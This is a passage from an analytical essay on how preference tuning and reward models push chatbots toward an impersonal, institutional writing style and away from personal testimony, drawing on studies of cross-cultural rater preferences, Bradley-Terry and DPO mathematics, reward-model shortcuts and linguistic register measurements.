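The Community Alignment research measures values, which are largely independent of an answer's rhetorical form. For example, "Many grieving families find comfort in prayer" expresses traditional values in an institutional style, while a widow's account of getting through the first winter without turning to religion would express secular values through personal testimony. A dataset could therefore cover the full range of values even if every answer in it read like a reference work.

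Zhang and colleagues' examples suggest that this happens. In reply to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o's four ordinary answers all began "Of course!" When it was asked for diverse values, its four answers each made a different suggestion: taking a break, talking through the task, working for just five minutes, or slowing down to enjoy the conversation. But all four are brief, friendly remarks from an assistant, and none includes a story or draws on anyone's experience.

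The prompt for the full dataset may have made this more likely because it included an instruction for Llama to leave out openings such as "As a X" or "From Y perspective". The instruction probably prevents caricatures, but it also removes the simplest way to show who is speaking.

A developer could adapt the remedy to style by asking for one encyclopedic answer, one that quotes a first-person account, one that urges the reader to act and one that tells a story. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this, so we don't know whether raters would choose the extra styles if offered them.

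Changing the language also changed the values the models expressed. In Hindi, some of them moved towards traditional and survival-oriented answers. For example, Zhang and colleagues asked a small Llama model for an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia. In English it wrote an essay paragraph about inclusivity and civic engagement, and in Hindi it wrote mostly a numbered list, with points about free access and saving time. The form changed along with the values, but both versions are impersonal.

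### Manners in eight countries

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, measured style directly. With the help of four professors who study culture and communication, they chose six situations in which good manners differ between cultures, such as offering food, giving critical feedback or talking about one's achievements. They paired each situation with eight relationships, including husband and wife, boss and employee, and neighbours. For each of the 48 combinations, OpenAI's o3 wrote an opening line and five replies that conveyed the same message in different styles. In one conversation, a friend explains what changed after a failed exam. In the proud version, the friend boasts of "a superior study routine", and in the humble one, the friend resolves to work "even more diligently".

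Three people from each of eight countries picked the reply that best fitted their own norms. Havaldar and colleagues numbered the replies from 1 to 5 and defined a country's accepted range as μ ± 0.674σ, where μ is the mean of its raters' picks and σ their standard deviation. This range would cover the middle half of a bell curve. They gave five models the situation, the relationship and the country, and asked for the most appropriate reply. An answer counted as correct if it fell within the range after rounding.

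On average, the models were right 64% of the time for the United States and the Netherlands, 59% for Nigeria, 52% for Japan and 49% for India. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models adapt best to Western norms. The gap between the United States and India is about seven of the 48 conversations, and it depends on the preferences of three Americans and three Indians. The pattern did not hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did slightly better for Nigeria than for the United States.

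The scoring also makes the countries hard to compare. If the three raters pick replies 1, 2 and 3, the accepted range covers three of the five replies, and a random guess is right 60% of the time. If all three pick the same reply, only that one counts, and a random guess is right 20% of the time. It is therefore harder to score well on a country whose raters agree. India's low score could mean that the models handle Indian manners poorly, or that its three raters agreed unusually closely.

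The study covers politeness, modesty and directness, but doesn't test what counts as evidence or in what order to argue. Its self-disclosure scale does come close to measuring attitudes to testimony. American raters favoured more self-disclosure than any other group, especially at work and in everyday dealings. If that held in a larger sample, Americans might be readier than most to accept the former tenant's "I reported mine two winters ago". One would expect the opposite if Western taste were making chatbots use less personal experience. The raters' norms also varied with the relationship (Indian raters, for example, expected more gratitude at work than within the family), so even a perfectly measured national average would be wrong for many conversations.

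### Tastes that cross borders

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, found that people from many countries preferred story morals written by GPT-4o to those written by people. Wu and Piper translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. Speakers of those languages living in the matching countries wrote a moral for each story, as did several models. In a separate survey, readers of all 14 languages made more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals for five of the stories. They chose GPT-4o's morals more often than the human ones in every type of comparison. When both morals were written by people, readers slightly preferred the one from their own culture.

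The models' morals seem to state values outright more often than people's do. For the novel from Korea, a German participant wrote "Fate takes strange paths", while one of GPT-4o's morals was "Self-sacrifice can bring great love." When Wu and Piper had GPT-4o label the morals using a standard list of ten human values, it found none of the ten in 36% of the human morals, compared with 3% of the models'. Google's Gemini, given the same task, found values more often in both groups, but still more often in the models' morals than in people's. The models' morals also varied less between languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of its 14 languages.

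Readers in many countries may therefore share a preference for clear, general and explicit statements, which are part of the appeal of institutional style. If so, preference tuning could produce that style without any Western raters. But the comparison slightly favored the AI-written morals. Crowdworkers wrote the human morals from translated summaries, and Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of them because they looked too much like AI writing, which may have removed some of the most polished. Readers were also choosing between stated morals, and might still prefer a story that leaves its moral unstated, as the ferry story does.

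In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) asked 57 IBM employees to compare harmful chatbot answers with versions that a second model had cleaned up. The employees chose the cleaned-up version 67% of the time, and their location, first language and experience had no significant effect overall. On questions about fairness, however, people whose first language wasn't English were much less likely than native speakers to choose the cleaned-up version. The abstract emphasises such differences more than the overall result.

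The interviews are more relevant to style. Candello and colleagues spoke to 17 of the employees, from eight countries including Brazil, India, France and Croatia. Participants wanted correct grammar and a professional tone, and often thought anecdotes were inappropriate coming from a model. One asked for answers that were "Less anecdotal, more backed by data", and another complained that an answer "sounded like a person in a bar". They were clearly describing the institutional norm. Although they came from different countries, they all worked for one technology company, which is a good example of Connor's "small" cultures. People who write reports for the same employer may agree about anecdotes because of their jobs, while their neighbours at home may have other preferences.

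If national tastes in style were strong, tuning a model on one country's raters should leave visible traces in its writing. A small experiment tested this with neutral conversations from PRISM. It used DPO to train copies of the same model on the choices of American, British, Chilean or Mexican raters, with about 600 pairs of answers for each country. In a comparison of 290 answers from the American and British copies, only three of 22 style features differed reliably, all by small amounts. The American copy used more colons and a slightly wider vocabulary, and the British copy used more question marks.

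A statistical classifier using all 22 features correctly identified which copy wrote an answer 52.7% of the time. Always choosing the American copy would have been right 51.7% of the time, since it wrote 150 of the 290 answers. The experimenters also compared all four copies with international opinion polls and found no reliable sign that a copy's opinions were closest to those of the country its raters came from.

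This comes close to a test that could show whose preferences shape a model's style, but it is too weak to settle much. The model had only half a billion parameters, and British and American readers have similar expectations of prose. The two groups also rated answers to their own questions rather than to a common set. Most importantly, they rated ordinary chatbot answers, so if the British raters had a distinctive taste for understatement, for example, they could have expressed it only when one of the answers happened to be understated.

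### How much of the variation lies between countries

Zhang and colleagues found that, in everyday requests, people's scores on the two value scales followed much the same distribution in all five countries. They had reason to expect differences, since Inglehart and Welzel built the scales to capture differences between societies. They attribute the similarity to the topics, since people ask chatbots for travel tips and help with writing, while the World Values Survey covers God, abortion and national pride.

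The largest national difference in their survey was in how often people chose Llama's default reply, which ranged from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States. By a rough calculation from the five national rates, though, a person's country accounts for only about 3% of the variance in whether they chose the default. The rest includes differences between individuals, differences between requests, and chance. The national difference can still matter, because a company that tested the default only on Americans would overestimate its appeal in the other countries.

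*The economics of global personality diversity* (2025) reports a similar figure for personality, with differences between countries accounting for 3.3% of the variance in the median trait.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) report a result in *PLURAL* that seems to contradict this. They trained a simple classifier on people's answers to a large international values survey to guess which of five countries each person came from. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

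Both results can be true, because small differences add up. If 3.3% of the variance in a trait lies between countries, the averages of two typical countries differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Someone using that trait alone to guess which of the two countries a person came from would be right about 55% of the time. With 100 such traits, all independent, they would be right about 90% of the time. Real survey answers are correlated, so reaching 90% would take more of them. A person's country can therefore be identified from a long questionnaire even when knowing the country does little to predict any single answer, and a rater choosing between two replies to a tenant is closer to answering a single question.

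Agarwal and colleagues also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values in their country, and people tended to pick answers from models trained on their compatriots' survey responses. But a Japanese reader might easily recognise one answer as typically Japanese and still prefer the other.

There is much less evidence about rhetorical style. In the story-moral study, people who shared a language wrote only slightly more similar morals than people who didn't. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity was about 0.42 across languages and 0.011 higher within one, a difference that could easily be chance. Havaldar and colleagues had too few raters to separate national taste from individual taste. None of these studies gave large groups in several countries the same facts as an encyclopedia entry, a personal account, an appeal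 and a story. Until one does, the best guess is that taste in style, like taste in values, varies mostly among people in the same country. If so, a chatbot that set its style by country would use the wrong style for many users, whichever kind of pluralism its developers had in mind.

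## How a reward model turns a majority taste into a general rule

Some raters may prefer encyclopedia entries and others stories, but a reward model gives each answer only one score. A story gets the same score whoever asked for it, unless the request contains a clue about the reader's taste. In standard preference tuning, the reward model averages the raters' choices, and the optimisation step then magnifies whatever lead one style has in the average.

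### From a 62% preference to a 99% habit

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of 0 means that A wins 50% of the time, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

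In the optimisation step, developers set the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model with a number called β. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × Σ new × ln(new / old)

where "old" and "new" are an answer's probabilities before and after training, and the sum runs over all possible answers. At the maximum, reward − β × ln(new / old) has to be the same for every answer, because otherwise shifting a little probability towards an answer with a higher value would improve the total. Rearranging gives

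new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

DPO has the same optimum.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer institutional style, 30% prefer testimony, and everyone picks their favourite style 80% of the time. Institutional answers win 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the comparisons, so the reward gap is ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. If the chatbot initially used the two styles equally often, and β is 0.1 (a common setting for DPO), the odds of an institutional answer rise from 1 to exp(0.49/0.1), or about 134, which means the chatbot now writes in institutional style more than 99% of the time.

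The jump is so large because dividing by β raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Their odds were 0.62/0.38, or 1.63, and a β of 0.1 raises this to the tenth power. The table shows the final share of institutional answers for other values of β and for a chatbot that rarely used the style to begin with.

| β | Style began at 50% | Style began at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 23% |
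| 0.2 | 92% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 94% |

The chatbot reproduces the raters' split only in the top left cell. With a β of 0.1, it would give institutional answers 77% of the time even if the raters were divided 55 to 45.

Institutional style may also start well above 50%. Lambert gives an example from a model trained to follow instructions but not yet preference-tuned. When asked what reinforcement learning from human feedback is, the model opens with a definition and an alternative name, as an encyclopedia would.

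In practice, answers differ in accuracy and completeness as well as style, which the example leaves out. A former tenant's account that answers the question should score higher than an encyclopedia entry that doesn't. Lambert rejects the view that RLHF is "just style transfer" partly because RLHF done well also raises scores on popular evaluations. Developers also usually stop training well short of the optimum the example assumes, because a chatbot optimized too hard against a flawed reward model starts to produce high-scoring answers that read badly. And if raters hardly ever saw the two styles side by side, the reward gap between them is little better than a guess. The winning style can also vary with the request, since the reward model scores each answer together with the prompt, so a parent who asks for a bedtime story will probably get a story.

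Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety Olmo 3 lost, which provides a rough check. They measured variety in meaning, not style, but even the larger of the two DPO losses was only 23%.

### What the pooled score leaves out

A different pool of raters could also produce the 62%, if every rater in it mildly preferred institutional style and chose it 62% of the time. The reward model would get the same training data, and tuning would produce the same chatbot. No one in that pool would lose much, whereas 30% of the raters in the original pool lose a style they firmly prefer.

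Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

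This rule favors compromises. In an invented pool, for example, 40% of raters like testimony best and advocacy least, 35% like advocacy best and testimony least, and both groups put the encyclopedia second. The remaining 25% put the encyclopedia first and split evenly on which of the other two comes second.

| Answer | First choice of | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 25% | 62.5% |
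| Testimony | 40% | 46% |
| Advocacy | 35% | 41% |

The encyclopedia wins easily even though the fewest people rank it first. Institutional style could therefore win in any pool whose members have different favorites but all find a neutral summary acceptable, even without any bias towards the style, Western or otherwise.

Pooling also ignores how much each choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would mostly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, so the minority lose information they need to pay for college because it mildly annoyed the majority. The former tenant's answer could disappear in the same way. Most readers may find its story of the landlord's silence distracting, but for a tenant who can't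 afford to move, it is the most important thing in any of the four answers.

A better algorithm can't fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, every method will fail to rank answers by average benefit for some population, because a choice between two answers doesn't reveal how strongly the rater felt. They warn that giving weight to strong feelings would cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants more stories from the chatbot might vote against a good encyclopedic answer to make stories more likely.

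Disagreement among raters can at least be detected. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They trained it on Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness ratings, and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness ratings. When it was trained on both, the figure fell to 53%, even though the training data did not indicate that there were two sets of instructions. The same method might reveal groups of raters with different tastes in style, but the researchers didn't look for them.

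Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 percentage points in Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment data. This was by far the most divisive feature in the data, and they estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. The strength of the preference varied with age, gender and education. A reward model trained on the pooled choices would learn that bullet points are better, and users who prefer paragraphs would have to ask for them.

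### Different pools reward different styles

Movva and colleagues trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, rather than choosing in advance which features to look for. They had a language model describe each difference in words. They then estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

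| Source of the ratings | Raised the chance of winning | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Definitive opinions (−8); declining to give any opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data | Advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting (−14) |
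| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset (+17) | Paragraphs instead of bullet points (−48) |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance (+10); informal language (+7) | |

PRISM's raters favoured something close to institutional style, while Reddit's users favoured nearly the opposite. The Reddit result is the best evidence so far that raters will reward testimony when they have the chance. Users there were upvoting comments by other people, many of whom had presumably lived through what they described. The result may not carry over to chatbots, because a reader who enjoys a stranger's story about a bad landlord might find the same story absurd from a machine. The feature also combines anecdotes with encouragement, so encouragement may account for some of the ten points.

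Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, compare answers from two anonymous models. Movva and colleagues tested the same features in every dataset and found that Arena voters liked an informal tone, while a dislike of informality was the largest effect they measured in PRISM. They warn that mixing such datasets, a common practice, may train models on contradictory signals.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used a simpler method. They had a language model mark which of two answers showed more of each trait on a list, then checked how often its marks agreed with raters' choices. Their measure runs from −1 (raters always choose against the trait) to 1 (always for it), with 0 for no relationship. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, structured formatting scored 0.17 and length 0.16, compared with 0.11 for factual correctness. Confident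 statements scored 0.10, and admitting limits or uncertainty scored −0.05. These traits overlap, since a long answer has more room for headings and facts. Raters also often can't check whether an answer is correct.

A second dataset, MultiPref, has ratings of the same answers by experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024. All of them favoured formal language, but GPT-4 Turbo did so more strongly (0.17) than any of the human groups (0.10 to 0.13). It also favoured length and formatting more strongly than they did. If newer AI raters behave the same way, replacing people with models would strengthen the preference for formal prose. Experts had the weakest preferences for all of these traits, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI raters may rely on simpler rules of thumb.

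The style that wins most widely is long, direct, confident and full of headings, closer to a consultant's slides than to an encyclopedia. On practical questions, raters tend to vote against answers that express uncertainty, so the "usually" and "may" in the encyclopedia's answer to the tenant could lose it votes. Movva and colleagues connect the result for Anthropic's data to a 2024 finding by Zhou and colleagues that training on that data made models overconfident. On controversial topics, PRISM's raters preferred neutrality to firm opinions but disliked answers that avoided the discussion altogether.

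A model that does well with voters can also be quite informal. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena that differed from the version it released. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts, using a similar scale. The Arena version was almost always longer (0.97) and more enthusiastic (0.95). It also used more personal pronouns (0.94) and was less formal (−0.37). How Meta trained it is unknown, so votes may not have caused these differences. But it would be odd for Meta to enter this version in a ranking based on votes if preference tuning always pushed models towards impersonal prose.

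### How a tendency becomes a shortcut

Preference data records how raters judged the answers they saw. The reward model has to score new answers, and it may apply a preference where the raters wouldn't have.

Movva and colleagues found a clear example of this risk in Community Alignment, where mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The topic was usually irrelevant to the conversation. When someone asked what to wear to a formal event, the winning answer suggested a classic black tuxedo, and a losing one urged them to rent or buy second-hand. The raters don't seem to have been hostile to the environment, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Zhang and colleagues had asked the model for answers with diverse values, and it apparently responded by bringing up sustainability in conversations about clothes.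 A reward model trained on these ratings could learn to penalise sustainability in general, even when a user cares about it.

The same could happen to personal stories. If a model is asked for varied styles and produces pointless anecdotes, raters will reject them, and the reward model may then penalise the former tenant's account too. So offering raters more variety, which worked well in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, helps only if the unusual answers are good examples of their kind.

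In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) tested what reward models learn from PRISM and from the English conversations in Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained the same small Llama reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of the raters, so that each comparison was in the training data for 20 runs and missing from five. A model has memorised a choice if it predicts it correctly only after training on it, but has learned something more general if it also does so on the runs where the comparison was missing. On unseen comparisons, the models predicted the raters' choices correctly 63% of the time for PRISM and 69% for Community Alignment.

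The reward models learned crude general rules. On comparisons they had not seen, they relied heavily on length, complexity and whether the answer complied with the request. When a rater had preferred a shorter or simpler answer, or a refusal, the models tended to get it right only by memorising it. In PRISM, many of the memorised choices were for very brief answers, some a single word. The ferry story is only a few sentences long and doesn't visibly answer the tenant's question, so the models would probably score it low for both reasons.

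In PRISM, the best predictor of a reward model's performance was which of the 21 chatbots had written the answers. The reward models weren't given the chatbots' names, but they could identify popular ones by their writing habits, and they rewarded those habits even when the rater had preferred the other answer. If people like a chatbot because it is accurate, a reward model may learn to reward its style, and the next chatbot trained with that reward model will copy the style whether or not it is as accurate.

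Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models for Community Alignment were much worse at predicting the choices of people with at most a secondary education, unless those people's choices were in the training data. This group looks like the outvoted minority in the worked example. But it made up only about 14% of some 770 raters, or roughly 110 people in the United States and India, and nearly all of them joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education and added hardly anyone else. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the group's English proficiency or choice of topics, and consider the recruitment wave the most significant difference. Education or any change in procedure between the waves could have produced the gap, and these data aren't enough to separate the two effects. In PRISM, the raters' characteristics made only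 a modest difference.

Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that their entire analysis shows only associations, and their reward models are small. A rerun with a model three times the size gave the same conclusions, but commercial reward models are probably far larger.

### Judging writing when both answers are correct

A reward model that relies on length and compliance should struggle when both answers are competent and only the writing differs. To test this, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench, described in *Beyond Correctness*. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, all written by language models, in genres from poetry and fiction to speeches and product manuals. They removed texts with factual errors, bad grammar or obvious failures to follow the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect, and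 each pair contains a higher-scoring text and a lower-scoring one.

Four standard reward models picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Similar models score up to 95% on the objective parts of an older benchmark. One of the four, AceMath, was designed for mathematics, so its failure at poetry is unsurprising, but the other three did little better. Two of the models have almost identical English results in each genre, which suggests a copying error in the published table.

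The three reward models that reason in writing before they choose averaged about 65% across English and Chinese texts. The headline result of 81.8% comes from one of these models on the English texts. The same model scored 73.3% on the Chinese texts, and the other two scored between 50% and 63%. Reasoning can't fully explain the higher scores, since general chatbots acting as judges averaged only 53.9%, and those that reasoned at length did no better than the rest. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model at the time, did worse than chance in both languages.

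The pairs are only loosely matched for length, although Ying and colleagues describe them as matched. The better English texts average 1,450 words and the worse ones 840, though the medians are closer (962 and 792). A preference for longer texts should have helped the reward models, so length does not easily explain their poor results.

The annotators applied a norm of their own. Their guidelines treat a subheading on every paragraph as a sign of formulaic writing, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters reward headings. The criteria for essays and biographies include whether the text conveys the author's emotion and experience credibly, which is a standard for testimony. A score near 50% suggests that the reward models mostly couldn't detect what the annotators valued. If they had a strong bias towards institutional style, they should have preferred the formulaic texts and scored well below 50%.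 Preference tuning with such a reward model wouldn't penalize vivid writing directly, but it would reward length and formatting and do nothing to preserve vividness.

### Favoured opinions and favoured style

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that the opinions favoured by seven open reward models from 2023 best matched those of people from the American South who had less formal education. Elle had the models score every possible answer to questions from US opinion surveys, converted the scores to probabilities, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. One might have expected the models to favour the opinions of highly educated people, since the long, formal and well-organised answers they favour resemble good schoolwork.

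The result is somewhat uncertain because the reward models' rankings of the education groups agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.91 for income groups). It may also have a statistical explanation. A reward model with no strong preference spreads its probability fairly evenly over the options, and so resembles whichever group is most divided.

Even so, the result is a reason not to infer whose style a reward model favours from whose opinions it matches, or the reverse. The survey options were short phrases with almost no style, and a model can learn its opinions and its taste in prose from different parts of its training. A reward model could easily give a high score to a view common in rural Alabama if the answer presented it with a heading and bullet points.

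## How tuned models write, and what happens to personal experience and advocacy

A reward model's preferences are only one influence on how a chatbot writes. The chatbot's developers also choose the example answers for SFT, decide when to stop training and usually give the finished model standing instructions. To see the combined effect, linguists count grammatical features in the model's text and in text people wrote in the same situation, then compare the two.

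### Measuring a register

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation, such as academic prose or casual talk. The linguist Douglas Biber developed the standard way to measure registers. He counted 67 features in texts from 23 registers and looked for those that rise and fall together, as Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for instance, are common in fiction and rare in legal contracts. Biber grouped the features into six dimensions, and a text's score on each is a weighted sum of its feature counts.

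| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, as in conversation | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Relies on the situation ("over there", "later") | Spells out what it refers to |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral exposition |
| 5 | Abstract | Not abstract |
| 6 | Composed on the spot | Planned and compact |

The former tenant's "I reported mine two winters ago" has a first-person pronoun and a past-tense verb, which move it towards the involved and narrative ends. "Protection against retaliation varies" has two nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives), which are typical of formal prose. The method measures only grammar, so the tenant's sentence counts the same whether or not the report happened.

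### Base and tuned models continue human texts

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025) gave models 500 words of a human text and compared the models' next 500 words with the author's. The texts ranged from academic articles and news to fiction, blogs and podcast transcripts. Tuned models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. One GPT-4o continuation, for example, describes a fighter who, "leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". Tuned models also used nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate.

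Llama 3 was the only family in the test with both base and tuned versions, and the base versions wrote more like people. Tuning gave Llama's writing some of the same features as GPT-4o's. This comparison covers everything Meta did after pretraining, so it can't show whether the raters' choices or the example answers were responsible.

The tuned style differs from bureaucratic prose in at least one way. Official letters often use the agentless passive, as in "your complaint has been received", but GPT-4o used it half as often as people did, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, an account of the same research.

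Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, reused 600 of these texts to test whether GPT-4o could tell the human continuation from an AI-written one. When GPT-4o had written the AI version itself, it was right 96% of the time for fiction but only 33% for podcast transcripts. It usually mistook its own version of speech for the human one, while a simple measure of stylistic similarity to the opening was right every time. A developer who used such a model as a rater might reward tidied-up speech as natural.

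Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on 16 models, using contemporary British texts and Biber's dimensions. They scaled each model's shift by how much the two halves of a human text differ, since a person's style also drifts within a text. Most models shifted towards a more informational style and more explicit references. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style. OpenAI's older base model, davinci-002, also did very well, and it is less likely than newer models to have learned from chatbot output.

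On average, scores on the narrative dimension barely changed, which is evidence against a general loss of storytelling. But the change may differ by genre. When Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's chat version with a version that continues text, scores on the involved and narrative dimensions shifted mostly in fiction and stayed about the same in news and academic texts. This comparison doesn't isolate preference tuning, because the text-continuing version had already been through some of it.

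Some of the chatbot voice comes from instructions rather than training. With the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in November 2023, GPT-3.5 wrote more like GPT-4 than like itself under a short prompt. In Czech, which has its own set of stylistic dimensions, even the best model was about as far from human style as the worst models were in English.

Nieth and colleagues object that continuation tests give a model an example of the register it is supposed to produce. They instead described a situation, such as posting a story on a creative-writing forum, and had seven tuned models work out the appropriate style. All seven wrote differently from people in all five registers tested, and the larger models weren't reliably closer. This method is more like ordinary chatbot use, but it excludes base models, which only continue text. Base models' advantage in the other studies may therefore come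 partly from the continuation task.

### Changes between model generations

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared base models from 2023 with tuned models that were mostly newer and larger. Each model wrote opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles from the headline and the first three words. Gude and colleagues parsed these paragraphs with a detailed computer grammar of English and measured the variety of constructions with the Shannon index, −Σ p ln p, where p is each construction's share of the total. The index is higher when a text uses more constructions and uses them more evenly.

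The tuned models scored lower than the older base models on both sentence constructions and types of word. At most 4% of the tuned models' sentences were short (up to about 15 words), compared with about a third of the journalists'. "I", "you" and "we" were typical of the older models, while adjectives and common nouns were typical of the newer ones.

The older models are a poor standard for judging whether a personal voice has disappeared from news writing. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) found that they used more pronouns than journalists did. Several of the examples Gude and colleagues give for pronouns are also quotations from other people, such as "It's not acceptable for a democracy." GPT-4o hardly ever quoted anyone, which they suspect is a result of training against made-up facts. Unlike a journalist,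 who may have interviewed a witness, a model that has seen only a headline would have to invent one, so leaving out testimony was the honest choice in this test.

The two generations also differ in size, pretraining data and prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate post-training as a whole, let alone preference tuning.

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, tried to isolate it with a formula. They had the base and tuned versions of six model families complete 42,000 biomedical abstracts. For each word they calculated

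shift = min(T − H, T − B) − max(0, B − H)

where H, B and T are the shares of 50-word passages containing the word in the human, base and tuned texts. If those shares are 10%, 12% and 20%, the shift is 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points. The formula subtracts any overuse already present in the base model. But the tuned models had been through SFT as well as preference tuning, so the result still combines the two. One of the six families was OLMo 2, and running the formula on its intermediate versions would be an obvious next step.

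When Juzek and colleagues counted all words, the tuned version was closer to human usage than the base version in five of the six model families. When they counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the tuned version was further away in four of the six. So tuning can make a model's grammar more human but its vocabulary less so. The study can't show how tuning affects first-person writing, because the researchers had another model delete asides containing "I" or "you" before they counted.

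Post-training can also remove a supposed mark of AI style. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.1 model for essays on ten topics. The base version used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned version used none in 9,241. This is very little data: if four dashes were placed at random across both sets of essays, all four would fall in the base version's essays about 5% of the time. The differences between companies are clearer. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, the later GPT-5.4 used 1.4, and two tuned Llama models used none. Freeburg attributes the differences to "RLHF", but uses the term as shorthand for all post-training. Whatever the cause, developers can evidently make the same habit more common or less common.

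### A trial with 100 American writers

People increasingly use chatbots to write for them, so a model's writing habits can replace their own. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write unaided and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. About half of the 55 used it lightly, for ideas or feedback, including 12 who refused to let it write any of the essay. The other 27 or so had it generate much of the text.

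GPT-4o, acting as judge, classified the heavy users' essays as neutral 68.9% more often, in relative terms, than the unaided ones. If 40% of the unaided essays were neutral, for example, 68% of the heavy users' essays would be, a difference of seven or eight essays. The heavy users' essays also had about half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. They relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while unaided writers tended to argue from personal experience.

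A model can change a writer's voice. One of the light users wrote a draft that gave "laughing at a great joke with family" as an example of happiness that costs nothing. GPT-4o mini suggested a version with "witnessing breathtaking moments" instead, which makes the same point but no longer sounds like a memory.

Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than unaided writers did. But they were just as satisfied with the essays and found writing them just as difficult. If people are content with an essay that doesn't sound like them, developers may not learn of the loss from user ratings.

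The light users' essays resembled the unaided ones, so access to a chatbot didn't by itself change how people wrote. But participants chose how much to use it, and someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness may be more likely both to have the chatbot write the essay and to submit a neutral one. The 68.9% figure compares only the heavy users with the unaided group, which loses the benefit of random assignment. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would keep it. The figure also depends on a single essay question and on how an AI judge rated neutrality.

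### Revising essays from 2021

The second part of the research avoids self-selection by starting from finished drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars, then revised them after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The table shows the changes from the first draft when the models made general revisions.

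| Feature | Students' revisions | Models' revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Usually under 5% either way | Down 40–60% |
| Adjectives | Usually under 5% either way | Up 57–90% |
| Positive words | Usually under 5% either way | Up 37–54% |
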